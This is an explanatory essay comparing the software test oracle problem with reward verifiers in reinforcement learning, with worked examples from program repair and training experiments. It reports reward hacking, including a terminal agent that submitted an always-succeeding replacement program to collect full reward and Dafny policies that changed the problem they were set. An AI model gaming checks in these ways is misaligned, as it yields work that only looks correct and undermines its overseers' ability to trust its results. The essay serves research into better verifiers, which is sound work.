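# What the Software Test Oracle Problem Teaches About Specifying Rewards for AI

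## Test oracles, verifiers and rewards

A software test needs an input to run the program on and some way of deciding whether the program handled it correctly. Suppose a short program counts the prime numbers below whatever limit the user enters. For a limit of 20 it should print 8, which anyone can confirm by hand. For a limit of eight billion it prints a nine-digit number that no one could check by hand in a lifetime. A count that is off by one looks just as plausible as the correct one, so the tester has the output but still does not know whether the test passed.

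In software engineering, a test oracle is any procedure or source that decides whether a program's behaviour on a given input is correct. It can be a printed table of results, a second program or a mathematician. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct output from incorrect output for a given input. People who train AI systems by reinforcement learning face a similar problem. They need a check that decides which of a model's outputs earn reward, and the model learns from the check's decisions, including the wrong ones.

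Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. A few years later Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking test output, such as tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal requirements. Michael Bolton (2015) quotes that passage in the DevelopSense post *Oracles Are About Problems, Not Correctness* and disagrees with it, because it assumes somebody has a correct answer to compare with. Elaine Weyuker had already challenged that assumption in "On Testing Non-testable Programs" (1982), since some programs are written because nobody knows the answer, and these have no expected output to check against. Academic writers took up her point, and Patel and Hierons (2018) observe in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* that they now use "oracle problem" and "non-testable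 system" interchangeably. Practitioners were slower to recognize the problem, and Kaner recalls in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that few of them grasped its extent before a conference talk by Doug Hoffman in 1998.

### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle gets its information.

A specified oracle checks behaviour against a formal specification, which states what the program must do in a language precise enough for a machine to evaluate. This kind accounts for 317 of the publications. One early system, DAISTS, let programmers write rules for data structures such as the stack, where the last item added is the first removed. For example, adding an item to a stack and then removing the top item should give back the original stack, unless it was already full. DAISTS ran the rule and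 the real code on the same inputs, and a mismatch meant a fault in the code or in the rule. The specification for the prime counter takes one line of mathematics, but evaluating it for eight billion means counting the primes again. Most industrial testers have no formal specification at all.

Derived oracles (245 publications) draw on the documentation, an earlier version of the program, a second implementation, or a property that correct outputs must share. Two teams could write the prime counter separately and compare their counts. A tester with only one version can raise the limit and check that the count has not gone down.

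An implicit oracle works without any information about what the program is for. A crash is nearly always a fault, and so is a write past the end of a block of memory. Fuzzing tools use this by feeding a program random inputs and reporting the ones that crash it. The check applies to almost any software, but passing it shows little about whether the output is correct. A prime counter that printed 7 for every limit would pass. Barr and colleagues also point out that the check is not quite universal, since a crash may be the desired result in a system built to find crashes.

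Where none of these is available, a person checks the output. Human testers draw on unwritten expectations and knowledge of the field. Checking takes effort, so much of the research in this category is about giving testers fewer and more readable cases to judge.

Language models can now write tests in quantity, but they are still worse at supplying the oracle than the inputs. *Nexus* (2025), which uses a panel of model agents to propose and revise expected outputs, argues that earlier methods concentrated on inputs and treated the oracle as secondary. Gan (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write tests from plain-language descriptions of a program. Test correctness rose from 28.59% to 42.54%, but the rate at which tests both exposed faulty code and had the right expected output rose only from 12.23% to 14.15%. The first measure can rise without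 the second because a model can get more expected outputs right by choosing easier inputs.

### Partial oracles

Weyuker argued that testers who lack a complete oracle can get by with partial ones. A tester who doesn't know how many primes lie below eight billion can still reject any output above four billion, because 2 is the only even prime. In Kaner's example, few people know offhand what 1.465732 times 2.74312 is, but they can tell it is not 7,000,000. Such checks catch some wrong outputs but miss others. For example, 367 million and 368 million both pass the four-billion check, though at most one is right.

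Barr and colleagues make this exact. They define an oracle *D* as a partial function from a test activity sequence (what the tester did to the program and what came back) to true or false. "Partial" in this definition means that *D* may return no verdict at all in some cases. They then imagine a ground-truth oracle *G*, which covers every case and always gives the right answer, and compare the two:

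- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so that everything it accepts is correct.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so that it accepts everything that is correct.

The four-billion check is complete, because no correct count fails it, but it is very far from sound, because it also accepts many wrong counts. Barr and colleagues write that an oracle cannot, in general, be both.

An unsound check can look reasonable. *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2019) describes a function meant to return the larger of two numbers. It contains an assertion, a condition that the program evaluates as it runs, which requires the result to be at least as large as each input. If a sign error makes the function return 1 for the inputs −1 and −110, the assertion still passes because 1 is larger than both. Also requiring the result to equal one of the inputs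 fixes the problem.

Kaner retells Hoffman's argument that every oracle built on expected results is incomplete. A program that adds 2 and 2 and prints 4 has produced the expected output, but it may also have taken ten hours, leaked memory, deleted a file or sent an email. Nobody can list every relevant feature of a machine's state before and after a run, so any expected result covers only part of what happened.

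Bolton concludes that a tester can use an oracle to recognise a problem but never to certify that the software is correct. A passing test is like one more white swan, which is consistent with the theory that all swans are white but doesn't prove it. This limit is acceptable in testing, where the job is to find faults and a pass means only that this check hasn't found one. It is more of a problem for someone who has to reward every pass, because the work being rewarded may still be wrong.

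### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs or actions, and one complete attempt at a task is a rollout. In an older method for training language models, a second model produced the scores, having learned to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that second model with an automatic check. For example, a program compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the submitted code against a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checks, traces the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek's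 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The check is inexpensive to run and needs no human annotation, and many researchers assumed it would be hard to game.

The verifier is the program, model or person whose verdict on an output becomes the reward for that output. In the simplest case, which *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes as $\mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^*]$, the reward is 1 if the response $y$ is equivalent to the reference answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. Mathematics and code often fit this form, but many other tasks do not, because a response can meet some of an instruction's requirements and miss others.

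A training step begins with a prompt. The policy samples a group of $G$ rollouts, and the verifier gives each one a reward $r_i$. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, then computes an advantage for each rollout, which is the distance of its reward from the group's average, in units of the group's spread:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

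The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses groups of eight attempts to train a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove code correct. If two of the eight pass, the average reward is 0.25, each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is about +2.65, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Among later variants, DAPO filters out groups whose rewards are all equal, and Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation.

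The formula uses only the verifier's verdicts, so if the one passing rollout out of eight passed by mistake, it still gets the +2.65. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. In the Dafny experiment, reward rose quickly during training, but the verifier gave partial credit for programs that compiled without passing verification, and a policy could also gain reward by changing the problem it was supposed to solve. *Automating Formal Verification* therefore treats its reward curves as a measure of how well the model satisfied the verifier, which need not be progress on the original tasks.

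### How the two fields correspond

The verifier corresponds to the oracle, the model's output to the program under test, and intent to the specification. Intent here means what the people setting a task want, whether or not they have written it down, so it covers more than most specifications do.

The notation of the two fields matches closely. Gupta and Joshi write $r^*$ for the reward the designer intends and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward the verifier emits, which correspond to *G* and *D* in the definitions of Barr and colleagues. The designer has to choose what $r^*$ rewards. If the designer wants valid reasoning as well as a right answer, then a right answer reached through flawed steps should earn nothing. Gupta and Joshi also warn that "a verifier is not an oracle", but they use "oracle" to mean a source that cannot err, so the warning does not rule out the comparison with testing. In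 the testers' sense, a verifier is an oracle with the usual failings.

Several recent works on AI agents use terms from software testing. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, audits the automatic graders of two benchmarks in which agents operate everyday software, and treats a correct run as the program under test and the grader as its test suite. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) calls a benchmark's reward function its "evaluation oracle" and plants seven classes of defect in it to see whether a set of checks can find them. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) discusses the oracle problem alongside reward hacking, which is getting high reward without serving the intent behind it. For coding agents, the test suite stands in for the real objective.

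The thing under test varies. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests the language model itself, which answers questions about a decision problem. A model checker, a tool that computes exact properties of a formal model, supplies the right answers. In training, the verifier judges a single rollout. If the rollout is code, the verifier may have to run it on dozens of inputs, each with its own expected output, before it can return one reward.

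All four kinds of oracle are used as verifiers. A proof checker applies a formal specification. A rule that code must compile and run without crashing is an implicit oracle, and people who rate answers are human oracles. Comparison with a reference solution, a solution accepted as correct, is a derived oracle, and sometimes the trainers have to have that solution written. For programming problems that come with neither a solution nor tests, *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) has a language model write a slow brute-force solution to serve as the oracle program, whose outputs are simulated results in Howden's sense. Models then write the code that generates test inputs, and the procedure discards any problem left with fewer than five test cases.

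### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A false accept is a verdict that passes an incorrect output. A false reject is a verdict that fails a correct one.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a false accept caused by a broken derived oracle. The task gave an agent an old program for comparing software version numbers and asked for a replacement. The old program reported success for every comparison the agent tried, including the claim that version 0.9.0 is at least 1.0.0. After a few probes, the agent noted the apparent bug, then submitted a replacement that reports success for any input. The verifier gave full reward because the new program's results matched the old one's. The task also asked for working version comparisons, which the replacement does not make, although it arguably reproduces the old program faithfully.

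In Abrich's example, an agent must send payment requests to the colleagues who have not paid their share of a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests. A run that sends one of them twice passes the same tests, because no test counts the requests. Three published training methods that use those tests would give this run the maximum reward, even though nothing in the setup is broken.

False rejects often result from differences in format. A checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Which error is more common depends on the verifier. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false rejects and no false accepts, while a language model acting as verifier produced 16.2% false rejects and 33.6% false accepts. The two errors also affect training differently, and their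 effects depend heavily on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error.

"False positive" has opposite meanings in software testing and in RLVR. For most testers, a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is an alarm about a correct program. Jahangirova and colleagues define the terms this way, and the glossary of the testing profession's certification board, which imbus reproduces, likewise uses *false negative result* for a missed defect. In RLVR, a positive is an output that the verifier judged correct, so both Gupta and Joshi and Abrich use "false positive" for a wrong output that passed.

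| Error | Usual name in testing | Usual name in RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| False accept | false negative, or miss | false positive |
| False reject | false positive, or false alarm | false negative |

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it makes no false accepts and complete if it makes no false rejects. Telling which fault an oracle has is hard in practice. Jahangirova and colleagues showed 39 people assertions and asked whether each assertion contained a false accept, a false reject or neither. They answered correctly 29% of the time, about what guessing would give.

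## Automatic program repair and the limits of passing tests

An oracle that sometimes accepts wrong programs can still be very useful for finding bugs. Whether it can also serve as a source of reward is less clear. The main argument against using it that way has three premises:

1. A program under test stays the same while the tester checks it. Its author was trying to write a correct program, and its faults are whatever mistakes slipped in.
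2. A partial oracle accepts some wrong programs.
3. A search that keeps whatever the oracle accepts can land on those wrong programs, and probably will if they are easier to reach than the correct ones.

If all three hold, an oracle that catches most of the mistakes programmers make may still be a poor target for a search.

One check on the prime counter raises the limit and confirms that the count has not gone down. Suppose the programmer stored the limit as a 32-bit number, which cannot hold anything above about 4.3 billion. A limit of eight billion wraps around, and the program counts the primes below 3.7 billion instead. That count is lower than the one for four billion, so the check catches a realistic mistake. But the program that prints 7 for every limit also passes this check. No programmer would write that program by accident, but a search that tries short programs first would find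 it long before a working prime counter.

Part of the effect comes from how few of the candidates are correct. Suppose a check passes every correct program and one in a hundred incorrect ones. If programmers submit 100 programs and 90 are correct, the check passes those 90 and, on average, 0.1 of the other ten, so nearly everything that passes is correct. If a search instead tries 10,000 random edits and only one is correct, the same check passes that one and about 100 others, so a passing program has only about a 1% chance of being correct. In reinforcement learning, each update also makes whatever passed more likely to come up again.

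When optimising a stand-in for a goal defeats the goal, the pattern is usually called Goodhart's law. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces the name to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. Software engineers have their own evidence about this pattern, because since 2009 some of them have been building programs that search for code that passes tests.

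### How GenProg searches for a patch

Automatic program repair tries to fix bugs without a programmer. The repair tool GenProg (Le Goues, Nguyen et al., 2012) takes a faulty C program and a set of tests. At least one test fails because of the bug. The others pass and represent behaviour that the repair must preserve.

GenProg first records which statements each test runs. A statement that only the failing test runs gets a weight of 1, and one that a passing test also runs gets 0.01 or 0, so most edits fall close to the bug. An edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps the two. GenProg never writes new statements, because its designers assumed that a program missing a safety check in one place probably contains that check somewhere else.

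The search keeps a population of 40 edited programs, called variants, and runs for up to ten generations. In each generation it scores every variant $P$ by the tests it passes:

$$\text{fitness}(P) = 1 \times (\text{ordinary tests passed}) + 10 \times (\text{bug-exposing tests passed})$$

High-scoring variants are more likely to survive, and GenProg combines and edits the survivors to make the next generation. It stops at the first variant that passes every test, then removes any edits that aren't needed to pass the tests.

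The designers recognized that such a search might produce a patch that passes the tests without properly fixing the bug. One of their examples is a web server that an attacker can crash with a malformed request. A variant that ignores all requests no longer crashes, so it passes a test that only checks whether the server is still running. They rule this variant out with an ordinary test that fetches a page. On 16 programs, an average of 77% of trials produced a patch. The designers inspected the patches and judged them acceptable.

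### What the patches did

A larger study in 2012 reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied the 414 patches behind that result and checked the programs' outputs. Only 110 patches gave the correct output for every input in the test suite that had guided the search.

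The other 304 patches had passed because the test scripts did not check whether the output was correct. Of the 78 scripts for libtiff, an image library, 73 checked only the exit code, a number that signals whether a program finished normally. The scripts for PHP, a programming language, were written in PHP, and GenProg's test harness ran them on the patched version. A patch that crashed PHP could therefore crash the test script too, and the harness counted some of those crashes as passes.

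Of the 110 patches that did pass the tests, five were correct, fixing two defects between them. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 were equivalent to deleting one statement or block of code, or to making the program return or exit early. Typically, only one test exercised the faulty feature, so removing the feature also removed the failure. In libtiff, a check against integer overflow was going off when it shouldn't. No test checked that it caught real overflows, so GenProg's patch could delete it and still pass. The deletion reopened a known security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

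Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that can only remove functionality. It can force a condition to be always true or always false, insert a return statement, or delete a statement, which gives it fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per defect. Kali found patches that passed all the tests for 27 of the same 105 defects, and correct patches for three. GenProg's figures were 18 and two. A patch that removed a feature could pass the same tests as one that repaired it, so a tool that could not write new code did at least as well as GenProg.

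Stronger tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and reran the search wherever it had gone wrong. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them incorrect. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg could not generate a correct patch for most of the defects. The search space of a later tool, SPR, contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches are in GenProg's search space. A better oracle can reject bad patches, but the search must still be able to generate a correct one.

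This cycle of adding tests ended quickly because GenProg has so few edits to choose from. A language model can write almost any program, so trainers who add a test for each exploit they find have much less reason to expect the exploits to run out.

### Held-out tests

Qi and colleagues analysed each patch individually. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) instead used a method from machine learning. They held out some tests from the search and ran them on the finished patches. A patch overfits if it passes the tests that guided the search but fails the held-out tests.

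The researchers collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six small assignments in a first programming course. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements. The researchers made the other mostly by running KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to exercise every branch of a program, on the instructor's solution.

When GenProg searched with the instructor's tests, the median patch passed 75% of the KLEE tests. TrpAutoRepair, a similar tool that searches at random, had the same median. Smaller samples of the instructor's tests led to worse patches. When the original program already passed most of its tests, the tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

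Patches were much worse when the two suites were swapped and the KLEE tests guided the search. One assignment asked for the median of three numbers. A student's attempt failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. One of GenProg's patches added a rule that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. For 6, 2 and 8, this rule returns 8 instead of 6. The patch still passed because only one of the six KLEE tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number was the median. The KLEE tests ran every branch of a correct solution, but they did not describe the median well enough to rule out this patch.

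The students' final versions also overfitted, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference in overfitting between those versions and the tools' patches. This weakens the first premise, since people do not always write programs independently of the tests. The students could resubmit as often as they liked, saw how many tests they passed, and were graded in proportion to that number. But a student who misunderstood the assignment would also fail held-out tests, so the result does not show that students were aiming at the score.

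Smith and colleagues tried two remedies for overfitting. Stripping unnecessary edits from a patch made no difference. They also combined several patches for the same bug into a program that returned the patches' most common output. For GenProg, this was no better than a single patch because the patches were too similar.

### What repair researchers did next

One response was to replace random edits with tools that use logic to work out what a piece of code would have to compute for the tests to pass, then construct code that computes it. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) found that these tools also overfit. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) reports that in their measurements on two benchmarks, between 73% and 81% of patches overfitted. A more exact method of satisfying the tests does not help much if the tests leave out important requirements.

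Automatically generated tests bring back the oracle problem, because they need expected outputs. Smith and colleagues suggest that the unpatched program could sometimes provide these. Such tests can catch a patch that breaks working behaviour, but they don't help with the original bug, where the unpatched program's output is wrong.

Another approach was to choose more carefully among the patches that pass. SPR's first passing patch was correct for 12 of the 105 defects. Prophet learned from a large collection of human patches what successful ones look like and tried similar candidates first, which raised the number to 14. GenProg had managed only two, but even Prophet left most of the defects without a correct patch. The gain over GenProg came from a richer set of candidates and from information outside the tests.

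Researchers also built ways to judge finished patches. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the field, lists held-out tests, generated tests and fuzzing, usually alongside a manual comparison with the developer's own fix. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026) examines the weaknesses of automatic overfitting detectors.

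Matching the developer's fix can be too strict a standard. One GenProg patch to OpenLDAP, a directory server, deleted a faulty loop and so limited the server to 127 kinds of request tag. The developers' fix kept the loop. Only about 30 kinds exist, so the two versions behave identically in practice. The deletion did no harm, but a judge has to know what the server is for to see that, because a harmful deletion could produce the same test results.

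The retrospective also cites a 2024 study of programmers who received suggested patches while debugging. Correct suggestions greatly improved their odds of success, and overfitted ones lowered them by a smaller amount. When tests wrongly accept a patch, a programmer can limit the damage by discarding it, but in reinforcement learning the test verdict is usually used directly to update the model.

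### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

Program repair shows that a search can exploit a partial oracle, but it does not show whether some better proxy would be safe from every search. Skalse and colleagues prove a theorem about this question for an agent that moves between a finite number of states, all reachable, and chooses from a finite number of actions, at least two. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected total reward under reward function $R_i$, with later rewards discounted.

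Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable on a set of policies $\Pi$ if it contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If $R_1$ is the proxy and $R_2$ the true reward, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are unhackable. A reward function is trivial on $\Pi$ if it gives every policy in $\Pi$ the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent on $\Pi$ if they rank its policies in the same order.

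The theorem is that if $\Pi$ contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on $\Pi$ are equivalent on $\Pi$. Roughly, a set of policies is open if any small enough change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies contains an open set. The set of policies whose value is within any fixed distance $\varepsilon > 0$ of the best also contains one, as does the set of policies that always favour one action with probability at least $\delta$, for any $\delta < 1$. The theorem therefore still applies if we consider only good or nearly deterministic policies.

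The proof relies on value being linear. If $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R_i(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

Each reward function thus has one direction in the space of visit counts along which value rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some step raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. From any point in an open set, that step can be made small enough to stay inside the set.

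Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but whose proxy reward counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice that scores higher on the proxy scores lower on the true reward. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, one time in ten, scores 0.1 on both measures, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Language models usually sample their outputs, so random policies are the relevant case for them.

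False rejects can also make a verifier hackable. Suppose a verifier accepts "0.5" but rejects the equivalent "1/2". A policy that always answers "1/2" is always right but receives no reward. A policy that answers "0.5" a tenth of the time and is otherwise wrong receives an average reward of 0.1.

The theorem covers all possible policies, but training reaches only some of them. Skalse and colleagues accept much of this objection. They call their definition arguably too strict, because a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward matters little if training would never find it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change. A neural network also cannot represent every policy, and the set of policies it can represent may not contain an open set, in which case the theorem does not apply. Skalse and colleagues give examples of such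 sets that allow unhackable proxies and others that don't.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that, on any finite set of policies where at least two differ in their visit counts, every reward function has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it. A training run passes through finitely many policies, so such a proxy exists for that run. But nobody knows in advance which policies the run will pass through, and they depend on which proxy is used.

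The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee against reward hacking but does not establish how often hacking happens. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. GenProg usually produced wrong patches, partly because its random edits were so rarely right. A language model has learned from human code and is more likely to write a correct program before it is trained against a verifier, which should help. Experiments are needed to measure how far that training then pushes it towards wrong programs that the verifier accepts.

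### Detecting a fault and ranking attempts

A test succeeds once it exposes a fault, even if it doesn't show which of two faulty programs is closer to correct. But a reward has to rank attempts, because training moves the policy towards the ones that score higher.

The median assignment shows that an oracle can detect a fault without reliably guiding its repair. The student's original program passed five of the six KLEE tests and six of the instructor's seven. GenProg's patch passed all six KLEE tests but only five of the instructor's. Both suites exposed the fault in the original, so a tester could have used either. But they rank the two programs in opposite orders, so a search that raises the score on one suite can lower it on the other.

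GenProg's fitness formula can also rank variants badly. Suppose the web server has five ordinary tests, plus one that sends the attack and checks only that the server is still running. The original program scores 5 and a full repair scores 15. A variant that ignores every request scores 10 by passing only the attack test, so GenProg is more likely to breed from it than from the original, which works except under attack.

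Sometimes the scores give no useful ranking. Most defects in the benchmark that Qi and colleagues studied had only one failing test, so a variant gets no credit for being partway to a repair. They argue that the search can then easily become random, and note that a random search reportedly found patches faster than GenProg. GRPO has the same problem when all the rollouts in a group fail. Partial credit ranks the failures, but a policy may learn to collect it and stop there, which was a risk in the Dafny experiment.

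A pass/fail check also treats all passing attempts alike. GenProg's designers counted every patch that passed as acceptable and left ranking them to later research. Prophet did rank passing patches, but it learned how from patches people had written, since the tests could not distinguish between patches that passed.

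## How verifier errors change what a model learns

Two verifiers can make mistakes equally often and still have very different effects on training. Random mistakes mostly slow learning. If the mistakes always favour the same kind of wrong output, the policy can learn to produce that output, and the verifier then makes more mistakes than at the start.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Let $\alpha$ be the false-accept rate among wrong rollouts and $\beta$ the false-reject rate among correct ones. If errors are random, every wrong rollout has the same chance of passing and so does every correct one. With $r^*$ as the intended reward (1 or 0) and $\tilde r$ as the reward the verifier emits, the average reward is

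$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,r^*.$$

The constant $\alpha$ cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average, which leaves the correct signal multiplied by

$$J = 1-\alpha-\beta.$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes correct and wrong rollouts equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong rollouts more often than correct ones.

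A verifier that passes 10% of wrong rollouts and fails 20% of correct ones has $J = 0.7$. In a group of eight with two correct rollouts, a perfect verifier gives an average reward of 0.25, so each correct rollout scores 0.75 above the average. With the faulty verifier, correct rollouts earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the group averages 0.275. Correct rollouts now score an average of 0.525 above the group, which is 0.7 × 0.75. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the errors change slightly. In a large group with the same mix, this lowers the 0.7 factor to about 0.68.

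Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for the course of training. If $p$ is the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the spread of the rewards, then in the simplest case

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Every other factor on the right is positive or zero, so the sign of $J$ alone determines the direction of change. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. A smaller positive $J$ only slows their decline.

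To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at chosen rates. Each figure below averages five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | False accepts | False rejects | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
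| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning changes direction where the formula predicts. The stronger prediction, that noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones, remains open because every noisy run was still behind when training stopped.

The two rows with $J = 0.3$ differ because $J$ doesn't measure the spread of rewards within a group. When a model solves 13% of its problems and the verifier rejects 70% of its correct answers, very few answers pass. Rewards within a group then vary little, and dividing by this small spread gives each pass more weight. This may be why false rejects did less harm than false accepts here.

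### How much random error training tolerates

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards in mathematics training, which leaves $J$ at only 0.2. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% under correct rewards. When half the rewards were flipped, which makes $J$ zero, the model learned nothing.

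In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found a similar tolerance in coding tasks. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and sometimes inverted every test result for a group of rollouts. Without noise, the trained model scored 0.890 on 90 validation problems. Scores stayed within one percentage point of that when they inverted up to 20% of groups and within about two points at 30%, but were much worse at 40% and above. These small differences are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

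Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one, which matches the $J$ formula when both error rates equal $p$. Flipping the rewards of individual rollouts at the same rate scrambles the ranking within a group. At 10% noise, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with individual flips, although Plesner and colleagues ran the individual-flip setting only twice.

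There are exceptions in both directions. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study trained for a fixed time and penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point. With such a penalty, the equations of Rad and colleagues predict a final accuracy that depends on $J$, so longer training would not recover the whole loss.

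Some models improve even when the rewards carry no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that random rewards, for which $J$ is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The paper attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, the limit GRPO puts on each update, which can amplify behaviors a model already has. Other researchers suspect that the model's training data included the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model can reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

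This casts some doubt on how much we can learn about verifiers from the mathematics results. Lv and colleagues also ran a version that rewarded typical reasoning phrases and never checked the answer, and Qwen2.5-7B again scored above 70%. Even a poor verifier can push a model towards behaviour it has already learned, but a model that has to learn something new may need better rewards.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reject the claims that training tolerates noisy data, because some of the supposedly wrong answers in that data were right. When they collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong to use as an answer key, 16.4% were correct. After they removed these, average accuracy over five benchmarks fell as the share of wrong answers in the key rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. These errors differ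 from random flips of the reward because the key holds one particular wrong answer to a problem, which the model already tends to give, and the verifier rewards that answer every time.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. They call it systematic if that chance also depends on something else about the question or the output, such as its format, a keyword or a particular bug. Gaps in a test suite cause systematic errors, because a wrong program that passes once will normally pass every time.

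Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one programming problem. One is correct, three are copies of the same wrong program, and four are wrong in other ways. Because the tests have a gap, the three copies pass along with the correct program, and the other four fail. Four rewards are 1 and four are 0, so the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of +1 and each failure an advantage of −1.

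| Rollouts | Total advantage, correct verifier | Total advantage, tests with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One correct program | +2.65 | +1 |
| Three copies of the wrong program | −1.13 | +3 |
| Four other failures | −1.51 | −4 |

The copies of the wrong program all push the policy towards the same output, so their advantages add up. The wrong program receives three times as much reinforcement as the correct one, and its probability rises relative to the correct one's. It is then likely to make up more of the next group and receive an even larger share of the reinforcement.

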